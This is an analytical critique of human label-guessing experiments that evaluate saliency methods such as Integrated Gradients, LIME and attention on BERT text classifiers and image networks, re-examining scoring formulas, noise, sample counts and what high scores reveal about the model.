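Each method has five accuracies per dataset, one for each number of words. To combine them, Lu and colleagues give more weight to the lengths at which people found the task harder. Let $p_{jk}$ be the share of texts recognised from the top $k$ words of method $j$, and let $K$ be the number of lengths, here five. The score is

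$$s_j = \sum_k w_k\, p_{jk}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\sum_j \sum_k p_{jk}}{K^2 \sum_j p_{jk}}.$$

The weight is easier to read after dividing the top and bottom by the number of methods. If $\bar p_k$ is the average accuracy of all methods at length $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all methods and lengths, then

$$w_k = \frac{\bar p}{K\, \bar p_k}.$$

A length at which people did worse than average therefore gets a weight above one fifth. For Integrated Gradients on film reviews, the calculation is:

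| Words shown | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all eight rankings | 52.6% | 56.1% | 65.3% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| Weight | 0.235 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.180 |
| Accuracy, Integrated Gradients | 74% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 87% |
| Weight × accuracy | 17.39 | 17.85 | 16.49 | 14.93 | 15.62 |

The bottom row adds up to 82.3, the published score. Lu and colleagues say the average covers all saliency methods, but it must also include the random baseline to produce their published scores. Without the baseline, Integrated Gradients would score 82.1.

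A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the experiment, and this can change the ranking. On news, vanilla gradient scored 72.88 and last-layer attention 72.81. Without LIME, last-layer attention moves ahead, with 72.74 to vanilla gradient's 72.70, although people's answers about both methods are the same. This happens because LIME's very poor results with five words had given that length more weight, and vanilla gradient did better than last-layer attention at that length.

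Lu and colleagues call the score a weighted average, but the weights add up to slightly more than 1 (about 1.011 on both datasets). The total always exceeds 1 unless all lengths are equally hard, and the excess could be large in a pool with many weak methods. If the average accuracies were 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 80%, for example, the same five accuracies for Integrated Gradients would give a score of 103.7.

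In the 2024 data these effects are small because average accuracy doesn't vary much with length. But scores from studies with different methods are not comparable, even if the texts and workers are the same. The accuracies at each length, or their plain average, are better for comparing studies.

### Results for reviews and news

Lu and colleagues report these results for film reviews, with accuracies in per cent:

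| IMDB | 5 words | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 74 | 81 | 87 | 80 | 87 | 82.3 |
| Vanilla gradient | 75 | 81 | 73 | 80 | 85 | 79.5 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 74 | 81 | 87 | 84 | 78.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 60 | 73 | 72 | 78 | 66.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 37 | 60 | 52 | 67 | 53.5 |
| Input×Grad | 46 | 46 | 60 | 56 | 52 | 52.1 |
| Random baseline | 25 | 42 | 41 | 55 | 54 | 42.9 |
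| LIME | 30 | 28 | 47 | 48 | 44 | 39.0 |

The results for news are closer together:

| AG News | 5 words | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 79 | 81 | 87 | 79 | 80 | 82.0 |
| Attention, all layers | 73 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 80 | 76.9 |
| Vanilla gradient | 65 | 72 | 69 | 80 | 77 | 72.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 56 | 72 | 77 | 79 | 81 | 72.8 |
| Input×Grad | 61 | 68 | 76 | 78 | 74 | 71.5 |
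| DeepLIFT | 61 | 61 | 69 | 72 | 77 | 68.1 |
| Random baseline | 46 | 57 | 70 | 77 | 73 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 33 | 61 | 69 | 82 | 75 | 62.9 |

Integrated Gradients came first on both datasets and LIME came last, just below the random baseline. The methods in between ranked similarly on both, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places.

Integrated Gradients' lead is more convincing on news than on reviews. On reviews, it was within two points of vanilla gradient at every length except 20 words, where it led 87% to 73%. Nearly all of its advantage in the score comes from that one length. On news, it beat every other method at 5, 10 and 20 words, by between 6 and 10 points.

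Two of the methods give a rough idea of how much of this is noise. Input×Grad and DeepLIFT shared about 35 of their top 40 words on reviews, yet with 40 words, people recognised 52% of the reviews from Input×Grad and 67% from DeepLIFT. The other five words may have made the difference in some reviews, but a 15-point gap between nearly identical lists is a good reason not to read much into a lead of a few points.

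Lu and colleagues say that Integrated Gradients, vanilla gradient and both kinds of attention were significantly better than the random baseline on both datasets, but they don't describe a statistical test. The largest differences are clear even without one. For example, people recognised 79% of news items from the five words Integrated Gradients ranked highest and 46% from five random words, a gap of about five standard errors. The result for last-layer attention is less clear. On news, it scored only 1.3 points more than Input×Grad, which they list among the methods that were not significantly better than random.

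Their tables show that people generally did better on news than on reviews when they saw few words, although they write the opposite. With five words, the average over all rankings was 59% for news and 53% for reviews, and people did better on reviews only with vanilla gradient.

For news, accuracy differs little between the methods when workers see 30 or 40 words. The four sample items in the workers' instructions are only about 20 to 40 words long, so at this length people see most or all of many items, whichever ranking is used. Even with 40 words, accuracy was only 73% to 81%, probably because the categories overlap. The sample item for "Science" is about a software company that is about to list its shares on the Bombay Stock Exchange, which many readers would call business news. If such items are common, around 80% may be close to the best that people can do on this dataset. Showing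 some workers the complete items would have shown whether it is.

Vanilla gradient did much better here than in the image study, where it came last of the four saliency methods on food. The text study used a different classifier and compared different methods, but the improvement makes sense because single words such as "dull" and "absurd" can suggest the label, whereas scattered pixels don't show any part of an object.

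### How random words can score 25% with two possible answers

People given five random words recognised only 25% of the film reviews, although tossing a coin would label half of them correctly. Two features of the scoring explain this difference.

Five random words from a review often contain no opinion. An honest worker then presses "I don't know", which counts as a failure, even though a random guess would be right half of the time.

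A tie also counts as a failure. Suppose a review is positive, and two workers answer "positive", two answer "I don't know" and one answers "negative". The true label ties with "I don't know", so the review counts as not recognised. With five votes and three possible answers, the true label needs at least three votes to win.

A simple calculation shows how low this can push the result. Assume that workers press "I don't know" 28% of the time and otherwise toss a coin. Each is then right 36% of the time, and the probability that at least three out of five are right is

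$$\sum_{m=3}^{5} \binom{5}{m}\, 0.36^m\, 0.64^{5-m} \approx 0.25.$$

This matches the observed figure, though real workers were surely not guessing at random. Some reviews will have had a word that hinted at the label among the random five, and others none.

On news, the random baseline is far above blind guessing. People who saw five random words recognised 46% of the items, while five workers choosing among the four categories by chance would recognise about 16% under the same voting rule. Treviso and Martins' program had also done well on news with random words.

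The review results should therefore be compared with the score for random words, not with the 50% that a coin would score. Input×Grad's 46% with five words is 21 points above random words shown in the same way. The scoring also hides a difference between methods, because a list that leads people to the wrong answer gets the same zero as one that leaves them undecided, although the first is arguably worse. Lu and colleagues released the individual answers, so others can count the two kinds of failure separately.

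### Explaining the order of the methods

Lu and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did best because it satisfies two mathematical conditions, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires that a feature gets a non-zero score if changing that feature alone changes the output. Implementation invariance requires that a method gives the same scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Vanilla gradient and Input×Grad violate sensitivity, and DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance.

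The results don't fit this explanation well. Vanilla gradient and Input×Grad violate the same condition, yet they scored 79.5 and 52.1 on reviews. Vanilla gradient's score was closer to that of Integrated Gradients than to that of any other method that violates the condition. The conditions also concern how the word scores relate to the classifier, and a list of words can meet both conditions without helping a person guess the label.

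To explain the weak results of Input×Grad, DeepLIFT and LIME, the researchers point out that saliency methods for text can't score words directly and have to score the numbers in the token embeddings, which adds complexity. But vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients use the embeddings too, and they came first and second on reviews.

My guess is that the sign of the scores is a better candidate. Attention weights are never negative, and neither are vanilla gradient scores if the experimenter uses the length of the derivative vector. Input×Grad adds up products that can be positive or negative, so an important word with the wrong sign drops to the bottom of the list. When a classifier is certain of its answer, the gradient at the text itself may be a poor guide to the sign. Integrated Gradients also produces signed scores, but it adds up gradients along a whole path, which should make the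 sign more reliable.

Lu and colleagues don't say how they reduced the 768 numbers per token to one score, so the guess may start from a wrong assumption. Ranking the Input×Grad scores by absolute value and showing people the new lists would test the guess. Input×Grad's weakness seems real, since Treviso and Martins, using a different kind of classifier, also found that it did much worse than attention on film reviews.

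Averaging attention over all layers worked better than using the last layer alone, mostly because of the shortest lists. With five words, the difference was 13 points on reviews and 17 on news. The comparison supports the claim that some earlier layers add something to the last one. Lu and colleagues go further and conclude that every layer contains valuable information, but they didn't test the earlier layers separately.

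### Did LIME have enough samples?

LIME was no better than random words in this experiment, which is surprising for such a widely used method. Across the five lengths and two datasets, people did better with LIME in five cases and worse in the other five. In the test by Vo and colleagues, about two thirds of the students' answers were right when they saw ten words from LIME, but that test used a different classifier and no vote.

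A likely cause is a shortage of samples, which are the altered copies of a text that LIME uses to calculate its scores. With too few, it can't isolate each missing word's effect on the output.

Lu and colleagues write that they used Captum, a software library of saliency methods, and that "all settings are default". Captum's code uses 25 samples for LIME by default. The accompanying description gives the default as 50, but the function uses 25, as does the older version documented in Captum's *Lime*. Lu and colleagues don't state the number, so their use of 25 samples is an inference.

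Other users of LIME work with far more:

- The program released by LIME's inventors uses 5,000 samples for a text, according to *LIPEx* (2023).
- Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, a tutorial for the same library, uses 32,000 samples to explain a single AG News item.
- Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested between 1,000 and 7,000 samples on BERT and two related models. On IMDB, small changes in the number produced very different explanations whenever it was below 4,000.

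Burger and colleagues also criticise an earlier study for making LIME look less stable than it is by using only 500 samples, which is still 20 times as many as the 25 discussed here.

A rough calculation shows how little 25 samples can reveal. Suppose a review has 200 words, none of which affects the classifier's output. Each word is present in about half of the 25 copies, and some will correlate with a higher output by chance. The highest of the 200 correlations will typically be about 0.5. With 5,000 samples, it would be about 0.04. A word that matters, such as "dull", has to exceed these chance correlations to be noticed, which is difficult in a long review where many words each contribute a little.

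By default, Captum's LIME fits these copies with a Lasso, a linear model that sets most of its weights to exactly zero. From 25 samples, a Lasso can normally give at most 25 words a non-zero weight, so at least 15 of the top 40 words would have a score of zero, and their order would depend on how the program breaks ties. In an experiment on medical data with 1,000 samples per run, *S-LIME* (2021) found that only three of LIME's top five features came up consistently over 100 runs. It names the Lasso as one reason for spurious choices.

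The older documentation gives the Lasso a default penalty of 1.0 instead of 0.01. If the classifier outputs a probability, a penalty of 1.0 forces every weight to zero, so all the words in the ranking are tied. The study probably used a newer version, but the paper doesn't specify which.

The overlap between the methods' word lists also suggests that LIME's lists were close to random. If a review has $N$ words, a random list of 40 will on average share $40/N$ of its words with any other list of 40. The average IMDB review has 231 words, which gives an overlap of 17%. But Lu and colleagues cut their texts at 256 tokens, which include punctuation and parts of words, so even the longest texts had fewer than 256 words, and this raises the expected overlap. Short reviews raise it too. If half of the reviews had 200 words and half had 100, random lists would share 30% of their words on average.

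LIME shared between 28.3% and 29.7% of its words with each of the other six methods. Random lists would overlap about this much if many of the reviews were short, but the paper doesn't report their lengths. The narrow range is stronger evidence that LIME's lists were close to random, because a random list shares the same fraction of its words with every other list on average. Vanilla gradient, by contrast, shared 58% of its words with attention over all layers but 38% with Input×Grad.

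The one example Lu and colleagues print is consistent with this. For a scathing review, five of the seven methods ranked "dull" among their top five words. LIME's top five were "sense", "woman", "for", "about" and "couple". Five words drawn at random from the review could easily look like this, though the researchers comment that LIME focused on prepositions that mean little to people.

This doesn't prove that the number of samples caused the low score. LIME might select words that matter to BERT but don't help people guess the label, in which case the low score would be a real finding about LIME. But Lu and colleagues note that LIME came first on two automatic scores in another group's experiments with BERT and IMDB, which would be very unlikely if its word lists there had been random.

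Settling the question would take little computing time or money. The researchers released the code for their explanations, so anyone can look up the number of samples and run LIME again with 5,000. For the 200 texts, that takes a million runs of the classifier, probably a few hours on one graphics processor. If the new lists differ from the old ones, people would have to judge them, along with the random baseline so that the new workers can be compared with the old. At the original rate of 330 yen for 100 tasks, 10,000 judgements would cost 33,000 yen, a quarter of the workers' total pay in the main experiment.

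## Checking whether more words help

Accuracy in the text study sometimes fell when workers saw more words. With Integrated Gradients on news, for example, workers recognised 87% of items from 20 words and 79% from 30. Lu and colleagues found many texts that workers recognised from a short list of words but not from a longer one. They call this a Flip and attribute it to added words that mislead the reader. But a different group of five workers saw each list length, and two such groups can disagree even about identical words.

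### What counts as a Flip

Let $A_k$ be 1 if the workers' vote recognised a text from its top $k$ words, and 0 if it did not. A text Flips with a saliency method if

$$A_{k_1} = 1 \ \text{ and } \ A_{k_2} = 0 \ \text{ for some } k_1 < k_2.$$

The formula in the paper requires this for every $k_1$, which can't be the intended meaning, because there is no list longer than 40 words.

With five lengths, there are 32 possible patterns of success and failure. Only six contain no Flip: success throughout, failure throughout, and the four in which all the failures come before the first success.

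Lu and colleagues' example is a negative film review with words ranked by Integrated Gradients. Workers recognised it as negative when shown the top 5 or 10 words, but not when shown 20, 30 or 40. The top ten words include "problem" and "ruins", which stay visible in the longer lists, so any misleading words must be among those added later. Lu and colleagues suspect "well" and "movie", but "movie" is a weak candidate because it was already in the top ten. The 30-word list also contains "creative writing", which could sound like praise out of context.

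### How often texts Flipped

The table divides the 100 texts in each dataset into three groups. Lu and colleagues report the first two, and the third is the remainder.

| Ranking | IMDB: Flips | IMDB: "aided" | IMDB: always recognised | AG News: Flips | AG News: "aided" | AG News: always recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 28 | 20 | 52 | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Vanilla gradient | 31 | 18 | 51 | 29 | 26 | 45 |
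| Attention, all layers | 18 | 27 | 55 | 20 | 19 | 61 |
| Attention, last layer | 27 | 36 | 37 | 10 | 39 | 51 |
| DeepLIFT | 50 | 34 | 16 | 23 | 33 | 44 |
| Input×Grad | 54 | 33 | 13 | 28 | 26 | 46 |
| Random baseline | 42 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 41 | 40 |
| LIME | 54 | 42 | 4 | 23 | 54 | 23 |

Lu and colleagues argue that Flips come from the nature of words, not from any particular saliency method. They say a single word can change the meaning of a whole text, unlike a single pixel in a picture. They suggest that reviews Flipped more often than news because one word can easily change the apparent sentiment. They found that some texts Flipped with many rankings, while over 30 of the 100 news items Flipped with none.

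The ranking matters too, since the number of Flips on reviews ranges from 18 to 54. A text may Flip with many rankings because it is hard to judge, not because it contains misleading words. The vote on such a text could go either way, whichever words people see.

The contrast with pictures is also untested, because Lu and colleagues ended each trial in the image study at the first right answer. If they had shown each mask size to different people, as in the text study, some pictures would have Flipped by chance. More pixels can also hurt a classifier. Müller and colleagues found that their network did worse on larger fragments of objects.

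### Flips that chance can produce

Suppose a text has an 80% chance of being recognised at every length, so extra words neither help nor mislead. If the five results are independent, the probability of a Flip is

$$P(\text{Flip}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{5} 0.2^{\,j}\, 0.8^{\,5-j} \approx 0.56.$$

The sum covers the six patterns without a Flip, and $j$ is the number of failures in each pattern. The probability also depends on how many lengths the experimenter tests. With two lengths instead of five, it would be 16%.

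The 56% shows that noise can produce Flips, but it doesn't estimate how many to expect, because real texts aren't all equally hard. Integrated Gradients averaged about 81% on news, yet only 15 items Flipped. Texts that nearly everyone or nearly no one recognises will rarely Flip, so most chance Flips come from texts in between.

In an invented set of 100 news items, people always recognise 70 and never recognise 10, and the vote on the other 20 is a coin toss at every length. Average accuracy is 80%. Each coin-toss item has a 26 in 32 chance of being a Flip, which gives about 16 Flips. About 71 items are recognised at every length, and about 13 fall into the remaining group. The actual counts for Integrated Gradients on news were 15 Flips, 70 items recognised at every length and 15 in the remaining group.

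So chance alone could produce about as many Flips as Lu and colleagues found there, though this doesn't prove that it did. The invented set also doesn't explain why accuracy reached 87% at 20 words.

Noise may also explain part of the difference between the datasets. Integrated Gradients had almost the same average accuracy on reviews as on news, but nearly twice as many Flips. The reason may be that some words change the apparent sentiment, or that the votes on reviews were less reliable. Less reliable votes would fit the lower agreement between the crowd and the laboratory's own members on reviews.

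### Texts that more words supposedly aided

Lu and colleagues describe the second group in the table as texts for which more words helped people recognise the label. They calculate it by subtracting the Flips and the texts recognised at every length from 100. The remainder includes texts that people recognised only after first failing to, but also texts they never recognised.

The published accuracies put limits on this error for Integrated Gradients on news. People recognised 80 of the 100 items from 40 words, including 70 that they recognised at every length. At most 10 items can therefore have gone from unrecognised to recognised and stayed that way, so at least 5 of the 15 "aided" items were never recognised. People also recognised 87 items from 20 words, so at most 13 were never recognised. More words therefore helped with between 2 and 10 of the 15 items.

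### Separating noise from misleading words

An experimenter can measure the noise by showing the same words to two groups. Groups A and B, with five people each, see a text's top 10 words, and group C sees the top 20. Among the texts that A recognised, B's failures show how often the vote changes when the words stay the same. If the extra words make no difference, C should fail about as often as B. If A recognises 80 texts and B fails on 8 of them while C fails on 20, the added words have probably misled people. The comparison may understate how many texts the added words make harder to recognise, because they will also make some texts easier, which lowers C's failures.

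With 100 texts, this takes 1,500 judgements, which would cost 4,950 yen at the rate Lu and colleagues paid.

To find out which texts are misleading, the experimenter can take the ones that Flipped and show them to perhaps 20 new people per length. The people must be new because the experimenter chose these texts based on the first answers, and a text chosen for an unlucky vote will usually do better the next time.

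The last step is to test the suspected word. In Lu and colleagues' example, one group could see the ten words plus "well", and another group could see the same ten plus a neutral word from the review. Both lists have 11 words, so a difference between the groups' guesses can't come from list length.

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, also asked people to guess a classifier's output, using film reviews. She highlighted ten words chosen by a gradient method, then replaced some of them with random words. When her results for right and wrong classifications are pooled, people's accuracy fell from 86% with no replacements to 80% with two, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. The number of words stayed the same, so their quality must have caused the decline. But replacing useful words with random ones also removes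 information, so the experiment doesn't show that the random words were misleading.

### Accuracy at different lengths

Average accuracy is less sensitive to chance than a count of Flips, because lucky and unlucky votes partly cancel out. In the text study, going from 5 to 40 words raised average accuracy across all eight rankings from 53% to 69% on reviews and from 59% to 77% on news. More words usually helped, but much less when the first five were already good. On news, accuracy with LIME rose from 33% to 75%, while accuracy with Integrated Gradients rose only from 79% to 80%.

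The best evidence that more words can hurt comes from the separate experiment with texts that BERT had misclassified. With Integrated Gradients on news, people recognised the true label of 50% of these texts from 5 words. As they saw more words, this fell to 40%, 37%, 34% and finally 26% from 40 words. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large and steady decline, and the first and last figures differ by more than three standard errors. None of the other rankings changed by more than 9 points over the same range. Perhaps the later words supported the label that BERT had wrongly chosen, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

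Nguyen compared 10 with 20 highlighted words for a simple neural network, using film reviews and online posts about Christianity or atheism. The four sets of explanations came from LIME with 500 samples, LIME with 5,000 samples, a gradient method, and deleting each word in turn. Pooled over these sets, workers' accuracy at guessing the label went from 85% with 10 words to 84% with 20 on reviews, and from 75% to 76% on posts. But the workers saw the highlighted words within the text, so the extra highlighting did not reveal any new words. This makes the result weaker evidence about tests that hide the other words.

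A very short list of words can also be too short for people even when it is enough for a classifier. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the least important words from inputs until removing any more would change the classifier's answer. Often only one or two words remained. One system used an accompanying paragraph to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and it still gave the right answer when the question was cut to "did". Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

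People did much worse with the shortened questions. On questions about paragraphs, their score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. The classifiers predate BERT, but the experiment shows that the fewest words needed to preserve a classifier's answer can be too few for a person.

### LimitedInk and the shortest explanation

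A rationale is a part of a text that is enough for a classifier to predict the text's label. Developers often try to make rationales as short as possible because they assume people find short ones easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, using their own system, LimitedInk.

LimitedInk has two parts, both based on BERT. One selects words, and the other labels the text from the selected words alone. If $m_i$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 for a hidden one, the training pushes the total towards a chosen length $k$ and penalises

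$$\sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}|,$$

which increases each time a visible stretch begins or ends. The system therefore prefers phrases to scattered words.

Shen and colleagues trained five versions of LimitedInk, which selected 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of a text. Unlike a ranked list, where the top 20 words always include the top 10, the 20% version may leave out words that the 10% version chose. A longer LimitedInk rationale can therefore lose a useful word as well as gain a misleading one.

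The researchers took 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had labelled correctly. For comparison, they selected random stretches of each review, matching the number of words and the average number of separate pieces. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden parts so people couldn't infer how long the review was. Mechanical Turk workers guessed whether each review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

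Each batch of five reviews included every length once, and the researchers rotated the lengths between groups of workers. No worker saw the same review twice. In total, 110 workers completed 1,169 batches.

When people saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk and 63% of the time with random text, and they were no more confident with LimitedInk. LimitedInk did better when people saw more of the text. The table shows the share of negative and positive reviews that people labelled correctly.

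| Text shown | Negative: LimitedInk | Negative: random | Positive: LimitedInk | Positive: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| 30% | 76% | 61% | 78% | 78% |
| 40% | 76% | 63% | 85% | 79% |
| 50% | 78% | 63% | 84% | 84% |

From 30% on, LimitedInk's advantage was mostly on negative reviews. People who saw random text recognised far more positive reviews than negative ones, which suggests they tended to answer "positive" when unsure. LimitedInk seems to have helped mainly by selecting the critical passages.

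Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest rationales are mostly not the best for people, and that the benefit of showing more words begins to level off at around 40% of the text. Earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly used 10% to 30%. The evidence that longer rationales help is fairly convincing because every group of workers saw all five lengths.

The evidence that random text was better at 10% is weak. There were only about 585 answers for each kind of text at that length, so a two-point difference is smaller than one standard error. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares how often people chose each label, not how often they were right. Different workers read the LimitedInk text and the random text, so a small difference in ability between the groups could also have produced the gap.

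The 40% can't serve as a general rule either. Shen and colleagues note that they tested only one dataset and one system. In Lu and colleagues' text study, people correctly labelled 87% of reviews from the 40 words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, about 17% of an average IMDB review. The vote of five probably raised that figure, and the reviews came from a different collection. Scattered words may also be more informative than phrases, as Chen and colleagues' experiment suggested.

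In a newer study of explanation length, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions, each with a written explanation from the model. When the answer was wrong, people had an estimated 25% chance of judging it correctly with a short explanation (95% interval 13% to 42%), 54% with a medium one (36% to 71%) and 31% with a long one (17% to 49%). The intervals are wide and overlap.

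The statistical model included a baseline difficulty for each question, which should help separate the effect of a hard question from the effect of explanation length. But each question had an explanation of only one length, and only seven answers were wrong, or about two per length, so one unusually hard question could make a length look unhelpful. Writing a short, a medium and a long explanation for every question, and showing each version to different people, would avoid this problem.

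## Judging what a high score says about the model

In Lu and colleagues' 2024 study, when BERT misclassified a text, a worker who guessed BERT's label was counted as wrong. But a faithful explanation of a mistake may well lead people to the mistaken label, so a ranking can score badly because it describes the classifier accurately. A ranking can also score well without describing the classifier at all, if it picks out parts of the input that people find informative.

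### The label that counts as correct

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The table gives the possible outcomes under two scoring rules.

| Classifier's label | Person's guess | Scored against the true label | Scored against the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | Right | Right |
| Cat | Fox | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fox | Cat | Right | Wrong |
| Fox | Fox | Wrong | Right |
| Fox | "I don't know" | Wrong | Wrong |

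The rules give different scores only when the classifier is wrong and the person picks either the true label or the classifier's label. In those cases, scoring against the true label rewards a method that ignores the classifier and uncovers the most cat-like part of a cat picture.

If a classifier is right 95% of the time, this affects one in 20 randomly chosen pictures, so it hardly changes the average. But people often want explanations for the mistakes. Lu and colleagues used the true label in both of their studies, whereas Chen and colleagues scored guesses from L2X's words against the classifier's label.

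### Texts that BERT misclassified

Lu and colleagues repeated their text experiment with 100 randomly chosen misclassified texts from each dataset and another 400 workers. The table shows the percentage of texts whose true label people recognised, averaged over the five list lengths.

| Ranking | Reviews: correctly classified | Reviews: misclassified | News: correctly classified | News: misclassified |
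|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 81.8 | 32.8 | 81.2 | 37.4 |
| Vanilla gradient | 78.8 | 38.0 | 72.6 | 24.2 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.4 | 30.8 | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| Attention, last layer | 67.2 | 31.2 | 73.0 | 23.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.6 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 24.6 |
| Input×Grad | 52.0 | 34.2 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| LIME | 39.4 | 30.4 | 64.0 | 22.4 |
| Random baseline | 43.4 | 38.8 | 64.6 | 21.6 |

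On misclassified reviews, people did best with random words. The differences from the saliency methods are small enough to be noise, but the methods' large leads on correctly classified reviews clearly disappeared. Accuracy fell by 48 points with attention over all layers and by only 5 points with random words. The reviews can't simply have been harder to judge, since that would have hurt accuracy with random words too. More likely, the top-ranked words often supported the label that BERT had wrongly chosen.

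The news items do seem to have been harder. Accuracy with random words fell from 64.6% to 21.6%, and Lu and colleagues conclude that misclassified texts are more ambiguous regardless of the model. Even with 40 words, which was most or all of the text for many items, people recognised only 21% to 26% of the true labels. Some of BERT's "mistakes" may be the answers most readers would give, as with the item about the Bombay Stock Exchange that the dataset labels "Science".

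Integrated Gradients was the exception on news. With five words, it scored 79% on correctly classified texts and 50% on misclassified ones, while random words scored 46% and 15%. Its lead over random words was therefore similar on both sets, at 33 and 35 points. None of the other methods scored above 29% with five words on the misclassified texts.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did well because its scores add up to the classifier's output, relative to the reference input. They think this may bring out useful words that the model hasn't yet learned to rely on. The result may also depend on which label the method was explaining, which they don't specify. A map for the true label would rank evidence for that label first, which would fit the 50% on news. But people recognised only 21% of misclassified reviews from the method's top five words, which fits a map for the predicted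 label better.

Lu and colleagues take the generally low accuracy as a sign that saliency methods work on misclassified texts, because they show that the model did not highlight the right words. But a useless ranking would also produce low accuracy. On news, average accuracy with six of the seven methods was within four points of accuracy with random words.

Counting guesses of the predicted label would separate these possibilities. In an invented example, people see 100 misclassified reviews with ranking A and the same 100 with ranking B:

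| Result of the vote | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 30 | 30 |
| Predicted label | 55 | 20 |
| "I don't know" or a tie | 15 | 50 |

Both rankings score 30% against the true label. Against the predicted label, A scores 55% and B scores 20%, so A usually conveyed the classifier's answer and B mostly conveyed nothing. The published tables for misclassified texts give only scores against the true label. If the individual answers that Lu and colleagues released cover these texts, anyone who also has BERT's predictions can calculate the scores against the predicted label.

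### Faithful rankings that people can't read

Predicted-label scoring doesn't help if people can't make sense of what the classifier used. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They hid pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss least reduced the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. They kept only the last 5%, about 51 pixels of a 32 by 32 photograph.

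The three networks tested did almost as well on these pixels as on complete photographs. ResNet18, for instance, was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% on complete photographs. On a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. The networks' average confidence was even slightly higher on the selected pixels than on complete photographs.

Four people tried to classify 100 photographs reduced in the same way, all of which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. The people were right 19.2% of the time, about twice the rate of blind guessing, perhaps because a few blue pixels suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird. Carter and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people got about 94% right on the complete photographs.

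This ranking would score poorly in a label-guessing test at 5% exposure, yet the pixels it selects are enough for the classifier. The classifier may use other pixels when it sees the whole photograph, so this doesn't quite prove that the ranking is faithful. However, the selection was closely tied to the network it came from. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, recognised only 25.8% of the photographs from the pixels selected for the first.

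Larger photographs gave similar results. For ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average about 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. In a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the plate's rim and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Very few people shown only that sky would guess "traffic light". Carter and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation method should show them, and that methods designed to match people's expectations could mislead users about how the classifier works.

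Words can cause the same problem. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained logistic regression classifiers on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, so ranking words by their weights is about as faithful as an explanation can be.

Some of the weights are surprising. "Problems" counts towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" counts towards a negative one, because customers tend to mention fit when a car part doesn't fit. Qu and colleagues asked 300 people whether such words indicated a positive or negative review. The 50 who had no help were right half of the time, which is no better than chance. People did significantly better with a pie chart showing how many positive and negative reviews contained the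 word.

The 50% doesn't show how often this would happen in a label-guessing test, because Qu and colleagues deliberately chose words that people would find unintuitive. They also showed one word at a time, and a reader who saw "no" next to "problems" would probably understand. But their classifiers ignored stopwords, which usually include "no", so a faithful ranking of the words they used might never include "no".

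An experimenter can look in advance for words that run against intuition. Qu and colleagues used BART, a language model, to estimate how likely people are to find a word positive or negative. For 600 words, its estimates correlated at 0.91 with participants' judgements. If a ranking scores badly on texts whose top words run against intuition but well on other texts, the low scores may be due to the words rather than the saliency method.

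### A map that may ignore what the classifier learned

Guided Backpropagation ranked second, behind Grad-CAM, in the crowd test of the 2021 image study. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Guided Backpropagation's maps barely depend on what a network has learned.

In their first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until none of the original weights were left. After each step, they compared the new saliency maps with the original ones. The maps from vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation did not, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

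The second test uses a network trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels. Such a network can memorise the labels, but it does no better than chance on new photographs. Maps from vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed substantially between this network and a normally trained one. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

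Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a classifier or training data. The two can look very similar. People can often recognise an animal from its outline, so an edge detector might do well in a label-guessing test even though its output doesn't explain a classifier.

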